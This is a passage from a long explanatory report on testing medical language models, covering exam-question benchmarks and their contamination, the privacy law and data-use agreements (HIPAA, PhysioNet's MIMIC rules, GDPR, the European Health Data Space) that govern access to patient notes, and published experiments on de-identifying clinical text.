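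Much of the remaining drop may come from questions that don't work without options. The MedMCQA question about chromosomes asks which "of the following" ultrasound findings is most strongly associated with an abnormal number. A model that can't see the list might name a finding that is equally good or better, and the judge would mark it wrong for not matching the reference answer. An accurate measure of what the models know would therefore fall between the 50.9% scored without options and the 82.3% scored with them. Current models clearly benefit from seeing the options, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that help a doctor would lack.

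The order of the answer options matters less than it used to, at least for the strongest models. Warner and colleagues shuffled the options and compared the best and worst scores from three runs. On a small benchmark called M-ARC, GPT-5.1's scores differed by 5 points, compared with 3 points when the order stayed the same, so most of the variation was probably chance. Grok 4 was an exception among the leading models: its scores differed by 11 points when the order changed and 2 when it didn't. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to order, and also lost more marks when MedBullets questions had a fifth option.

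### Contamination

The features that make exam questions convenient also make contamination likely. MedQA has been public since 2021, so developers may unintentionally include its questions in training data. A filter for exact copies will miss a paraphrase in a study guide or a discussion on a student forum.

Developers can also train on exam questions deliberately and within the rules. MedQA provides 11,450 questions for developing a model, separate from its 1,273 test questions, and MedMCQA provides about 187,000. Training on these isn't contamination, because the model never sees the test questions. But it teaches the model the patterns of a particular exam, and some of the resulting improvement may be useless outside that exam.

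The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Outside researchers usually can't do this because most companies don't publish their training data, so they have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has memorised the questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. If a model is given five heart conditions and reproduces the original question, about a man whose crushing chest pain began two hours ago, that question was probably in its training data. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions, 26.8%, and the lowest rate for any model was 9.3%.

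These rates suggest memorization but don't prove it. The model only had to produce a question that tested the same knowledge, not the exact text, and a knowledgeable model can often infer such a question from the answer options. The models with the highest exam scores also reconstructed the most questions, but they may have memorized more or may be better at inference.

If memory had a large effect on the scores, models should do much worse on questions they couldn't reconstruct. They did somewhat worse, by 7.4 points on average. If this entire difference came from memory and a model could reconstruct a quarter of the questions, its overall score would be inflated by about 2 points (a quarter of 7.4). The true effect could be larger, because a model might remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question. It could also be smaller, because questions that are easy to answer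 are probably also easier to reconstruct.

New exams provide another check because their questions have had little time to enter training data. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 medical licensing exams. The models came out in the same year as the 2025 exam. Grok-4, the lowest scorer, made about 35 mistakes. Even if all of them were on the 2025 exam, and half of the questions came from it, Grok-4 would have scored about 91% on that exam.

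Some contamination of MedQA is therefore likely and may add a few points to a model's score, but it probably doesn't account for most of the rise since 2022. The Japanese results would be hard to explain if models could only repeat American questions they had already seen, although new exams often resemble old ones.

### Whether exam scores measure clinical competence

The core of Alaa and colleagues' construct-validity objection is that a model could answer every exam question from real knowledge and still be bad at clinical work. A medical student's pass on a licensing exam is informative partly because students also examine patients, write notes under supervision and see what happens when a treatment fails, and those who know more tend to be better at these things. A model can acquire the same knowledge without any of that experience, so the usual link between exam scores and other skills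 may not hold.

In Singhal and colleagues' study, Flan-PaLM had the best MedQA score of its time, but a panel of clinicians judged that only 61.9% of its written answers to the public's health questions agreed with the scientific consensus and that 29.7% were potentially harmful. After the researchers adapted the model with a small number of example answers, agreement with the consensus rose to 92.6%, almost the same as for clinicians' answers (92.9%), and potentially harmful answers fell to 5.8%. A few examples could hardly have taught the model much new medicine, so it must already have had most of the knowledge but lacked the ability to write a good answer, which the multiple-choice questions had not tested.

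The main argument for exam questions is that they are an easy way to catch models that lack necessary knowledge. If a model doesn't know that ticagrelor can cause breathlessness, it may not understand why a cardiologist switched a patient from it to another drug. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a model, though a high score isn't enough to trust it.

This defence is strongest for small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, which may be the only choice for hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company. These models still differ widely on MedQA. The smaller models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored between 67.5% and 94.0%, while the larger ones were all within 6 points of each other. So MedQA is not saturated for a hospital choosing among small models. However, it overstates their ability. On the three sets that the researchers also ran without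 answer options, the larger model from each company led its smaller counterpart by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them.

How much knowledge a model needs to have memorized also depends on the job. OpenEvidence, a tool that gives doctors suggestions based on medical literature, scored 89.6% on licensing-exam questions, while Gemini scored 97.4% on the same questions, according to eMarketer. A doctor who wants to check the source of a recommendation might reasonably prefer OpenEvidence despite its lower score. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that the study behind these figures is contested and there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

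Both sides of the debate could test their views by giving twenty models with very different exam scores the same clinical jobs, such as writing discharge summaries from real notes. If the models with the best exam scores also wrote the best summaries, a cheap exam could replace some of the expensive testing. If the two rankings differed widely, exam scores would be little help in choosing a model for that job. The main obstacle is getting permission to run real patients' notes through all twenty models, including those that companies offer only over the internet.

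## Laws and agreements that control access to patient records

A researcher who wants to test how well a commercial model writes discharge summaries has to obtain notes from real hospital stays and send them to a model that runs on a company's computers. She would also like to publish the test so that others can repeat it. Privacy law affects all of these steps, but the main obstacle is more often the contract she signs to get the notes. US federal privacy law allows a hospital to share properly de-identified notes with anyone.

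### Obtaining notes from an American hospital

The main American law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its Privacy Rule covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital generally needs a patient's written authorization before it gives identifiable records to an outside researcher. The exceptions, listed in *§ 164.512* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, include studies for which a review board has waived the requirement. Even then, under the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the hospital can't release an entire medical record unless someone has specifically justified the need for it. A test of discharge summaries might need that justification, because it may well require years of old notes.

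The Privacy Rule's limits do not apply to de-identified notes. A hospital can de-identify notes by one of two methods, Safe Harbor or Expert Determination. The section of the regulations that defines these methods last changed in 2013, before researchers began testing ChatGPT on patient notes.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household:

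- names
- places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people)
- dates more precise than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
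- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Suppose the discharge summary of the man with chest pain contains these lines:

> Mr Doyle, 58, former president of the state university, was admitted on 3 March 2026. Ticagrelor was stopped on 4 March. A chest CT is due on 20 April.

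After Safe Harbor, they become:

> [Name], 58, was admitted in 2026. Ticagrelor stopped in 2026. Chest CT due in 2026.

His former job has to be removed because it would identify him when combined with almost any other detail, as guidance from HHS, the US health department, explains. Removing the dates damages the test, because a good summary would tell the man's doctor that the scan is due in about six weeks, and the model can't work that out without them.

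The list of identifiers is hard to apply to free text. HHS requires a hospital to remove any recognizable identifier, wherever it appears, but "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. If "Newark, NJ" appears alone in a note, it may stay, because it could be the patient's address or the site of a car accident. Rare events can also identify people. HHS gives the example of a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies and appeared in the news.

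Expert Determination is more flexible. A person with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and documents the reasons. The expert can keep or slightly alter details that Safe Harbor would remove. HHS describes replacing a patient's age with a random one within a five-year window. An expert might also approve moving all of the man's dates by the same number of days, which would preserve the six-week gap before his scan. But HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and requires no particular qualification, so two experts could reach different conclusions about the same notes.

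HIPAA also provides for a limited data set, which keeps more detail but remains under the Privacy Rule. The hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations:

| Form of the notes | Dates | Does HIPAA require a data use agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Year only | No |
| Expert Determination | Whatever the expert approves | No, though the expert may want one |
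| Limited data set | Full dates | Yes |

The researcher would probably prefer the limited data set, but if she passes it to a model company working on her behalf, she has to make sure the company accepts the same restrictions she did. None of these rules requires a hospital to share anything, and a hospital loses little by refusing. If it agrees, it has to pay for the de-identification and takes the blame if a name is left in the records.

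### Using MIMIC instead

Researchers who can't get notes directly from a hospital often use MIMIC, a set of de-identified databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain data on hospital and intensive care stays, including test results, drugs, billing codes and free-text notes such as discharge summaries. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays and their reports.

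Researchers download MIMIC from PhysioNet, a website that began in 1999 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models* (Clifford, 2026) traces the site to a set of 48 half-hour heart recordings, which its creators first mailed to other laboratories on magnetic tape. By June 2025, the site had 215 open databases and more than 150 others that require approval.

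MIMIC is one of the datasets that require approval. To get access, a researcher completes a free online course on research with human data and submits information about herself and her project. Students and postdocs also name their supervisor as a reference. PhysioNet's staff then check that the researcher has a legitimate interest in the data. This typically takes one or two weeks, according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, but in June 2026 the site warned of significant delays because of staffing changes. PhysioNet also blocks users in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela from some datasets to comply with US rules on the transfer of sensitive data, according to a July 2025 notice in its *Latest News* (2026).

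Finally, she signs a data use agreement with ten terms, which PhysioNet publishes. She promises not to try to identify any patient or institution, not to share access with anyone else, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. If she comes across a detail that might identify someone, she has to report where it is. If she publishes her results, she must publish her code. Her obligations continue even if she ends the agreement.

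### Sending the notes to a commercial model

The agreement doesn't mention language models. In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025), PhysioNet's managers interpret the promise not to share access as a ban on giving the data to third parties. They apply the ban to online platforms and to APIs, which let a researcher's program send text to a company's model and receive the reply.

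But the same notice gives conditions for using cloud services and APIs. The company must not store the data, a condition known as zero data retention. The researcher should also check that the company doesn't train models on the data and that its staff don't read it. She is responsible for compliance and must not use a service if she can't fully verify how it handles data. PhysioNet strongly recommends local models, which run on the researcher's own computers.

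The ban and the conditions are hard to reconcile. Most likely, a researcher may use a commercial model if it meets every condition, since PhysioNet's answers to common questions describe "limitations" on APIs, not a complete ban. But the conditions are nearly impossible to meet if taken literally. PhysioNet warns that a service may fall short of its zero-retention promise because of internal logging or temporary copies, and says it can't verify companies' practices. University researchers can't verify them either, because they can read a company's contract but can't inspect its servers.

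HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports that major language model providers promise zero data retention only to enterprise customers. A graduate student with an ordinary account would have to use a local model or find a university department whose contract includes that promise.

PhysioNet used to give more practical advice. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) included the same ban on sharing but suggested specific services:

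| | Guidance dated April 2023 | Rule of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services suggested | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini on Google's Vertex AI, Claude | None |
| Main concerns | Training on the data, human review | Training, human review, any storage |
| Preferred option | One of the named services | A local model |

The older page mentions Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023, so PhysioNet must have edited the page after April 2023. The 2025 rule still seemed current in late November 2026. PhysioNet's news page listed nothing newer on language models, and its FAQ still required zero retention.

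A researcher at a hospital may find it easier to use the hospital's own notes, even if they contain patients' names. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* allows clinicians to enter identifiable patient information only into approved tools. These include a chat system that runs OpenAI's models, and Amazon Bedrock, which gives access to models from several companies. So a doctor at Columbia can give a commercial model the notes of a current inpatient, while a researcher with old, de-identified notes from Boston may not be allowed to do the same.

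The difference makes some sense, because Columbia can negotiate contracts with its suppliers and employ people to enforce them, whereas PhysioNet deals with thousands of separate users. But it means the researcher's choice of models depends more on her employer than on how sensitive the notes are.

### European rules

Under European law, removing names from patient notes often does not make them free to share. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that organizations may process only on specific legal grounds, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. If a hospital replaces each patient's name with a code and keeps the key, the notes are pseudonymised, but they are still personal data for the hospital because it can reverse the code.

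They may not be personal data for a recipient who doesn't have the key. In Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the judges considered an EU banking agency that had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to Deloitte, an auditing firm. They held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But they also held that the agency's duty to tell people about the transfer applied regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. (The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.)

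By this reasoning, the Lyon hospital would have to tell patients who would receive their notes, while a model company that couldn't identify anyone might have no duties under the GDPR. That condition is hard to meet for free text. If a note mentions that the patient used to run the local university, the company can identify the patient without the key.

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data. Member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They also support exempting scientific research from some obligations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).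 The European Parliament had not then agreed its own position, so negotiations on the final text could not begin.

A bigger change for testing will come from the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data across the EU. The regulation that created it entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research will apply only from March 2029. European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* sets out the main dates:

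| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Deadline for several of the Commission's detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Research access begins for most data, including electronic health records |
| March 2031 | Research access extends to the remaining data, such as genomic data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the research network |

Researchers will be able to apply to a public body for a permit. The permitted purposes include testing and evaluating AI systems, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Researchers will receive anonymised data unless they can show that they need pseudonymised data, and they will not be allowed to try to identify anyone. Patients will be able to opt out, though their data may still be used for certain important public purposes.

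Researchers will have to work inside a secure computing environment from which nobody can download personal data. They could run a local model there. They probably couldn't send pseudonymised notes to a commercial model that runs only on its company's servers, because the notes would leave the environment. For researchers to use such a model, the company or a cloud provider would have to install it inside the environment. The new system could therefore give researchers notes from many more hospitals, in many more languages, but still leave them unable to test some of the most widely used models.

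### Publishing the test and letting others repeat it

In the US, HIPAA would let a researcher who has run her test on MIMIC publish the de-identified notes together with her questions and reference answers. But PhysioNet forbids publishing individual notes, even as examples in a paper, without the patient's explicit consent. She can't ask for that consent, because she has promised not to find out who the patients are. PhysioNet suggests that authors use synthetic examples instead.

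The restrictions also cover new datasets that researchers make from MIMIC, which the 2025 rule calls "derivatives". For example, PhysioNet applies the same ten-term agreement to DiSCQ, a set of questions that medical experts asked while reading MIMIC discharge summaries. If our researcher writes a rubric that quotes the notes, she will probably have to release it under the same access restrictions, and anyone running her test on a commercial model will face the same questions about storage and human review.

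Other researchers can still repeat her test if they get access to MIMIC. Each person needs individual approval, so a professor can't share a copy with a class. They will have her code, because the agreement requires her to share it. The model may be harder to get. If it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they can run exactly the same version years later, but a company may have changed or withdrawn a commercial model by then.

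Tests on a hospital's own notes are usually much harder to repeat. If the Columbia doctor publishes a score but the hospital keeps the notes, outsiders have to trust that the notes were typical and the marking was fair. Warner and colleagues' complaint about MedHELM's private data is an example. Gated data such as MIMIC are a useful compromise, since hundreds of laboratories can check a result without anyone posting the notes online.

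In PhysioNet's annual competitions, teams submit programs, and the organizers run them on test data the teams never see. According to Clifford, the organizers also require each team's training code and check that it reproduces the results. This approach would be easy to copy for open-weight models, but a company that sells access to its model is unlikely to hand over the model itself, let alone its training code.

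Restricting access to patient notes helps testing in one way, because the notes should end up in training data less often than public exam questions do. But approved users can train local models on MIMIC, so a test that uses its notes may be contaminated for a medical model that was trained on them.

### Which hospitals and models get tested

Because of these rules, researchers tend to use the same few sources. MIMIC is free, requires no negotiation with a hospital and comes with code from earlier studies. Researchers without a hospital job have few comparable sources of discharge summaries. PhysioNet has a large number of databases, but many of these contain recordings of the heart or other signals and no notes. The other common source is a researcher's own hospital, as with MedHELM's tests from Stanford.

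A test on MIMIC notes measures how well a model handles the English, the abbreviations and the habit of copying text between notes at one hospital in Boston. A high score is weak evidence that the model would perform well at a hospital in Lyon, where the notes are in French and the drugs have different brand names.

The rules also favour open-weight models. PhysioNet lets researchers use local models "without restrictions", but a commercial model requires an unusual contract and a judgement about the company's servers. Researchers may therefore publish detailed results on real notes for models that few doctors use, while the commercial models that hospitals buy are tested mainly on exam questions or privately. OpenAI's models still dominate the studies in Chen and colleagues' review, but most of those studies didn't use real patient data.

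### Whether the restrictions are too strict

The best reason for strict rules is that a disclosure can't be undone. If a researcher posts a thousand discharge summaries online and one of them identifies a woman with HIV, deleting the file won't remove the copies that others have made. De-identification that works today may fail later, as more personal information appears online and software gets better at matching it to patient records. HHS notes that, for this reason, some experts certify data as de-identified only for a limited time.

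HIPAA lets hospitals share de-identified notes without patients' consent, so most of the people in such a dataset never agreed to help test commercial software. Some would object even if nobody could identify them. The European Commission calls trust a "fundamental enabler" of its new system. Patients who distrust researchers may opt out or tell their doctors less, which would make the records worse for both testing and care.

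Identifying someone from de-identified data is difficult. HHS explains that an attacker needs details that are unique to the patient, a second source that links the same details to a name, and a way to match the two. A series of blood pressure readings may be unique, but very few people have a list of such readings with names attached. Basic demographic details are riskier. The combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code.

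That is a large reduction, though 0.04% of the US population is still more than 100,000 people. The figure also comes from tables of basic facts, so it is a poor guide to free text. HHS warns that a doctor's account of a patient's history and lifestyle may easily reveal who the patient is. Discharge summaries, which are among the most useful records for testing, are therefore also among the hardest to share safely.

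Restrictions can also put patients at risk. Hospitals already use commercial models on real notes, and if independent researchers can't test those models on similar notes, errors may go unnoticed until they harm someone. Roger Mark, a founder of PhysioNet who died in 2026, believed that medical data should be open to "essentially the entire world community of research people".

Strict rules are much easier to justify for publishing patient notes than for sending them to APIs, because anyone can copy published notes and nobody can take them back. Sending de-identified notes to a company that has agreed not to store them exposes them to far fewer people, and hospitals accept a similar arrangement for notes that include names. PhysioNet could save each researcher from having to investigate services alone by naming those whose contracts meet its conditions, as it did in its earlier guidance.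 It would then have to keep checking those contracts, which may be too much for an organization that is struggling to process applications. The remaining risk would depend largely on how many names and other identifying details de-identification had missed.

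## Experiments on removing identity from clinical text

De-identifying a table is fairly simple. The hospital deletes the columns for names, addresses and phone numbers, and shortens each date to a year. Free text is harder because identifying details can appear anywhere. A sentence about a rash can contain a surname, the patient's employer or the street where an ambulance collected him.

Identifiers are also rare. They made up 0.83% of the text, or about 890 of 107,110 words, in the 102 Dutch intensive care notes used in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Many look like ordinary words. In "Dr May may see him in May", the first "May" is a name, the second is an ordinary verb, and the third is part of a date.

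HHS warns that a story can identify a patient even if it leaves out the name. If the man with chest pain fell ill while cutting the ribbon on a new bridge, readers of the local paper would recognise him. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that the Safe Harbor list suits tables but does not account for such links between a person's identity and the details that remain after the listed identifiers are removed.

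### Recall and precision

To test de-identification software, researchers have people label every identifier in a set of notes and then compare the labels with what the software removed. Two measures matter most:

recall = identifiers removed / all identifiers

precision = identifiers removed / everything removed

Suppose a patient's notes contain 100 identifiers, and the software removes 120 items, 95 of which are identifiers. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 79%. The five identifiers it missed threaten the patient's privacy. The 25 wrong removals damage the text, for example by deleting "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease".

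De-identification software with 99% recall would still expose 10,000 identifiers in a release containing one million. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested such software on 494 discharge summaries with an average of 59 identifiers each. If a program missed 1% of these at random, about 45% of the summaries would contain at least one missed identifier (1 − 0.99^59). The real share would probably be lower, because misses tend to cluster in difficult notes.

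People miss identifiers too. *A privacy-preserving distributed filtering framework for NLP artifacts* cites a test in which 14 clinicians each found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers. It also reports that manual work costs about $50 an hour, at 20,000 words an hour. At that rate, the median emergency patient's file in Wisconsin, which has 58,662 words, would take about three hours and cost nearly $150. Hospitals with millions of notes therefore need software.

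### Rules, dictionaries and trained taggers

The oldest programs search for patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and check words against lists of names and places. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) report that patterns alone found only 57.4% of identifiers in notes from a Texas children's hospital. Philter, a program from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), instead removes any word that it can't confirm as safe. When Burkin ran it on nursing notes, about 14 out of every 15 removals were wrong.

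Trained taggers are neural networks that learn from notes in which people have labelled the identifiers. They use the surrounding words, so they can often tell Dr May from the month, but they may do badly on notes unlike those they learned from. Burkin cites a 2023 experiment in which a tagger found 39% of the names in a set of intensive care nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. The comparison may have favoured the dictionary tools, since researchers had developed deid, one of the best known, on these same notes.

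In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) trained a tagger on notes from Antwerp University Hospital in Belgium. It found 98.9% of the identifying text in other notes from that hospital, but only 87.0% in notes from general practice.

### Language models

A general-purpose model can look for identifiers without special training, given an instruction and perhaps some examples. Burkin combined Gemma 4, an open-weight model that ran on one workstation, with a tagger and a set of patterns. The program removed anything that any of the three flagged. A more cautious version left out the tagger. The table compares both with older tools:

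| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and dictionaries) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained tagger) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 4 and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
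| Gemma 4, patterns and tagger | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

The full combination missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in the nursing notes. Nearly half of its removals were wrong, but they removed only 0.57% of the other text because the notes contained so few identifiers. Gemma and the tagger worked well together because they made different mistakes. Gemma was much worse at reviewing its own findings, and rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers when Burkin asked it to do so.

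The discharge summaries are a less realistic test. They come from MIMIC-IV, which has blanks where the identifiers used to be, and Burkin filled the blanks with invented details. The test therefore leaves out any identifiers that MIMIC's own de-identification missed, which may be the hardest to find.

Palacios and colleagues studied a different problem, the local terms used at a single hospital. They tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, which contained 5,322 labelled identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of them with a standard prompt. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were local terms such as "TCH" (the hospital's initials) or "Mark Wallace Tower". When the researchers added these kinds of terms to the prompt, the model found 48 of the 61. They wrote the new prompt after studying errors on the same notes, so the gain might be smaller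 on other notes.

A missed "TCH" is also less serious than a missed surname, because anyone who gets notes from Texas Children's Hospital probably knows where they came from. The missed abbreviation matters more if the notes are combined with notes from other hospitals, because the name of a specialist hospital, a rare cancer and a date may together identify a child.

Language models generally have trouble finding locations. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,381 varied notes from Stanford. The models were good at finding dates and phone numbers, but none found more than 66% of locations. Posada and colleagues estimated that running one of the cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on all of Stanford's notes would cost about $694,000. They trained a small tagger to imitate it on an ordinary workstation, but average recall across the categories fell from 90% to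 81%, a large loss of privacy for the money saved.

### Why published error rates are hard to compare

Recall is measured against human labels, which contain mistakes. In Palacios and colleagues' study, the models removed 414 apparent identifiers that nobody had labelled. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed every one. After the researchers corrected the labels in the ten notes with the most disagreement, Claude's recall on those notes with the standard prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. The drop would be smaller across the whole set, since these were the worst notes, but labelling errors probably make other published recall figures somewhat too high as well.

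Studies also differ in which identifiers they count. *Morpheus* (2026), a study of Greek clinical text, discusses an earlier test in which a model removed 99.2% of identifying characters from German letters. The test covered only the patient's name, date of birth, number and address. It left out doctors' names and dates of care, which are among the most common identifiers in clinical notes.

Studies also define successful removal differently. Burkin counts an identifier as found if the software removes any part of it, while Posada and colleagues require the software to remove at least 80% of its characters. The definition makes a large difference for Philter, which removed some part of 99.4% of the identifiers in Burkin's discharge summaries but only 83.3% of the identifiers' characters.

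Accuracy, the share of all words that the software classifies correctly, is the least useful measure, because a program that removed nothing from the Dutch notes would be more than 99% accurate. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) found two earlier papers that reported only accuracy. It also found that the performance of three tools fell by 5–25% as notes got longer, so results on short notes may not apply to discharge summaries.

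### Replacing identifiers with realistic ones

Software can replace identifiers with invented ones instead of blanking them out, a method known as "hiding in plain sight". If the software blanks out "Doyle" nine times and misses the tenth, the remaining "Doyle" is obviously real. Changing the first nine to "Harris" would leave two surnames in the text, and a reader couldn't easily tell which one belongs to the patient. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes this method as part of Stanford's routine for removing identifiers.

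*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* cites evidence that human readers fail to notice about 70% of the real identifiers left in such text. By that figure, readers would spot about 3,000 of the 10,000 missed identifiers in the earlier example. A modern language model might spot more. Replacing a name with the same substitute every time keeps the story easy to follow, but it gives an attacker more to work with if the software misses the real name even once.

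Posada and colleagues shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, between 3 and 90 days, and UCSF does the same with a shift of up to a year.

### From a missed identifier to an identified patient

A missed identifier, such as a doctor's surname, a ward name or the date of a blood test, often doesn't reveal who the patient is. In the Texas notes, 72% of the labelled identifiers were dates, which rarely identify anyone on their own. But a single full name may be enough to identify a patient, so 10,000 missed identifiers could expose a handful of patients or thousands, depending on what the identifiers are.

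Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, measured re-identification directly. They used notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and trained a model to match de-identified notes to the hospital's list of patient details. Even after the best of three de-identification tools had masked more than 20% of the text, the model picked the right patient for 9% of the notes. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes relied on combinations of ordinary facts. In one case, age, sex and city were enough, because nobody else on the list shared all three.

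The model needed confidential hospital data and a large set of training notes, and the researchers had selected notes that contained many of the details on the list. This 9% is therefore not an estimate of how often strangers could identify patients. But the model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might do better with the same information.

Public information can be enough to identify some patients. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital data from Washington State that included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. News reports about 81 named patients led to unique matches in the data for 35 of them. People whose accidents make the news are unusually easy to find, so the rate for ordinary patients would be much lower. The data were also in tables, and clinical notes would have contained more detail about what happened.

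The most reassuring evidence comes from UCSF, which has de-identified more than 130 million notes on 2.76 million patients with an improved version of Philter. *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents for information extraction* (Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outside firm checked five batches of two million notes. The firm searched them for more than 70 million personal details from the hospital's database, and the developers fixed the leaks it found after each round. It concluded that no identifiers remained and that the risk of re-identification was extremely low. According to Hellemans and colleagues, the firm found that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk, or fewer than about 690 people.

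The audit is much larger than most tests of de-identification, but it wasn't fully independent because one of the paper's co-authors worked for the firm. A search for known names and addresses can't detect identifying details in a story, such as one about a man cutting a ribbon. UCSF gives the notes only to its own researchers, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download them.

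Small audits provide much weaker evidence. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* reports that reviewers found no direct identifiers in 400 de-identified Japanese records. The usual upper limit after zero findings is 3 divided by the sample size, so if those records were a random sample, up to 0.75% of the rest could contain a direct identifier. In a release of a million records, that would be up to 7,500.

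### Clinical information lost

Aghakasiri and colleagues asked how much medical information de-identification destroys. They ran several tools on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, with invented identifiers in place of the originals, and on 204 Canadian letters referring patients to rheumatologists. A computer scientist and a physician then reviewed 500 wrong removals by each of three tools on each set:

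| Notes | Tool | Wrong removals that changed clinical information | Of these, high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 of 500 | 387 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 of 500 | 218 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 of 500 | 195 |
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 22 of 500 | 15 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 of 500 | 10 |
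| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 of 500 | 67 |

These are shares of the tools' mistakes, not of the notes. Llama 3.3 wrongly removed about 25 words or parts of words from each discharge summary. If half of those mattered clinically, as in the sample, the average summary lost about a dozen useful ones. That is a small part of a document of more than 1,000 words, but the losses could include the name of a drug.

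Hospitals can prevent some of this loss. An earlier version of Philter deleted gene names because it misclassified them as people's names, so UCSF added a list of more than 43,000 gene symbols to keep. Hellemans and colleagues' system reports ages more precisely for younger children, since a paediatrician learns very little about a two-month-old baby from "0 years old".

Stronger privacy guarantees usually mean losing more information. Miranda and colleagues tested differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output reveals little about any one patient. In text, this means replacing words with others, often with similar meanings. At the stricter settings, fewer than ten of the labelled links between a drug and a disorder survived, too few to train a model to recognise them. Notes altered this much would be useless for testing a discharge summary.

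### How removal changes a test

Removing details can make a question impossible to answer. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) reports a score of zero on questions about exact values when placeholders replaced the details. The score was 3.3% when broader categories, such as age bands, replaced them. These scores reflect missing information rather than a lack of ability, so a test designer should drop such questions or change their reference answers.

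Shifted dates avoid this problem for questions such as how long the man with chest pain must wait for his scan, but they can introduce new errors. Suppose the software moves his dates back by 40 days but misses the date he stopped ticagrelor in a pasted copy of a note. The record will then contain two stop dates, 40 days apart. A model might reasonably infer that he took the drug for another 40 days, and be marked wrong. Removal can also make a test easier. A placeholder such as "[DOCTOR]" shows a person's role, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the note.

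A hospital could measure these effects by running the same model on the original and de-identified versions of the same notes, inside its own secure systems. If the scores were similar, outsiders could trust results from the released version more. Each task would need its own comparison, because removing dates may hardly affect a test of billing codes but ruin one about follow-up appointments.

### Releasing a test set

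Test sets are much smaller than hospital archives, so people can check every note after the software has finished. A thousand discharge summaries like those in Aghakasiri and colleagues' study contain about 1.1 million words. At the rates given above, one reader could check them in under 60 hours for about $2,800, though wages have probably risen since.

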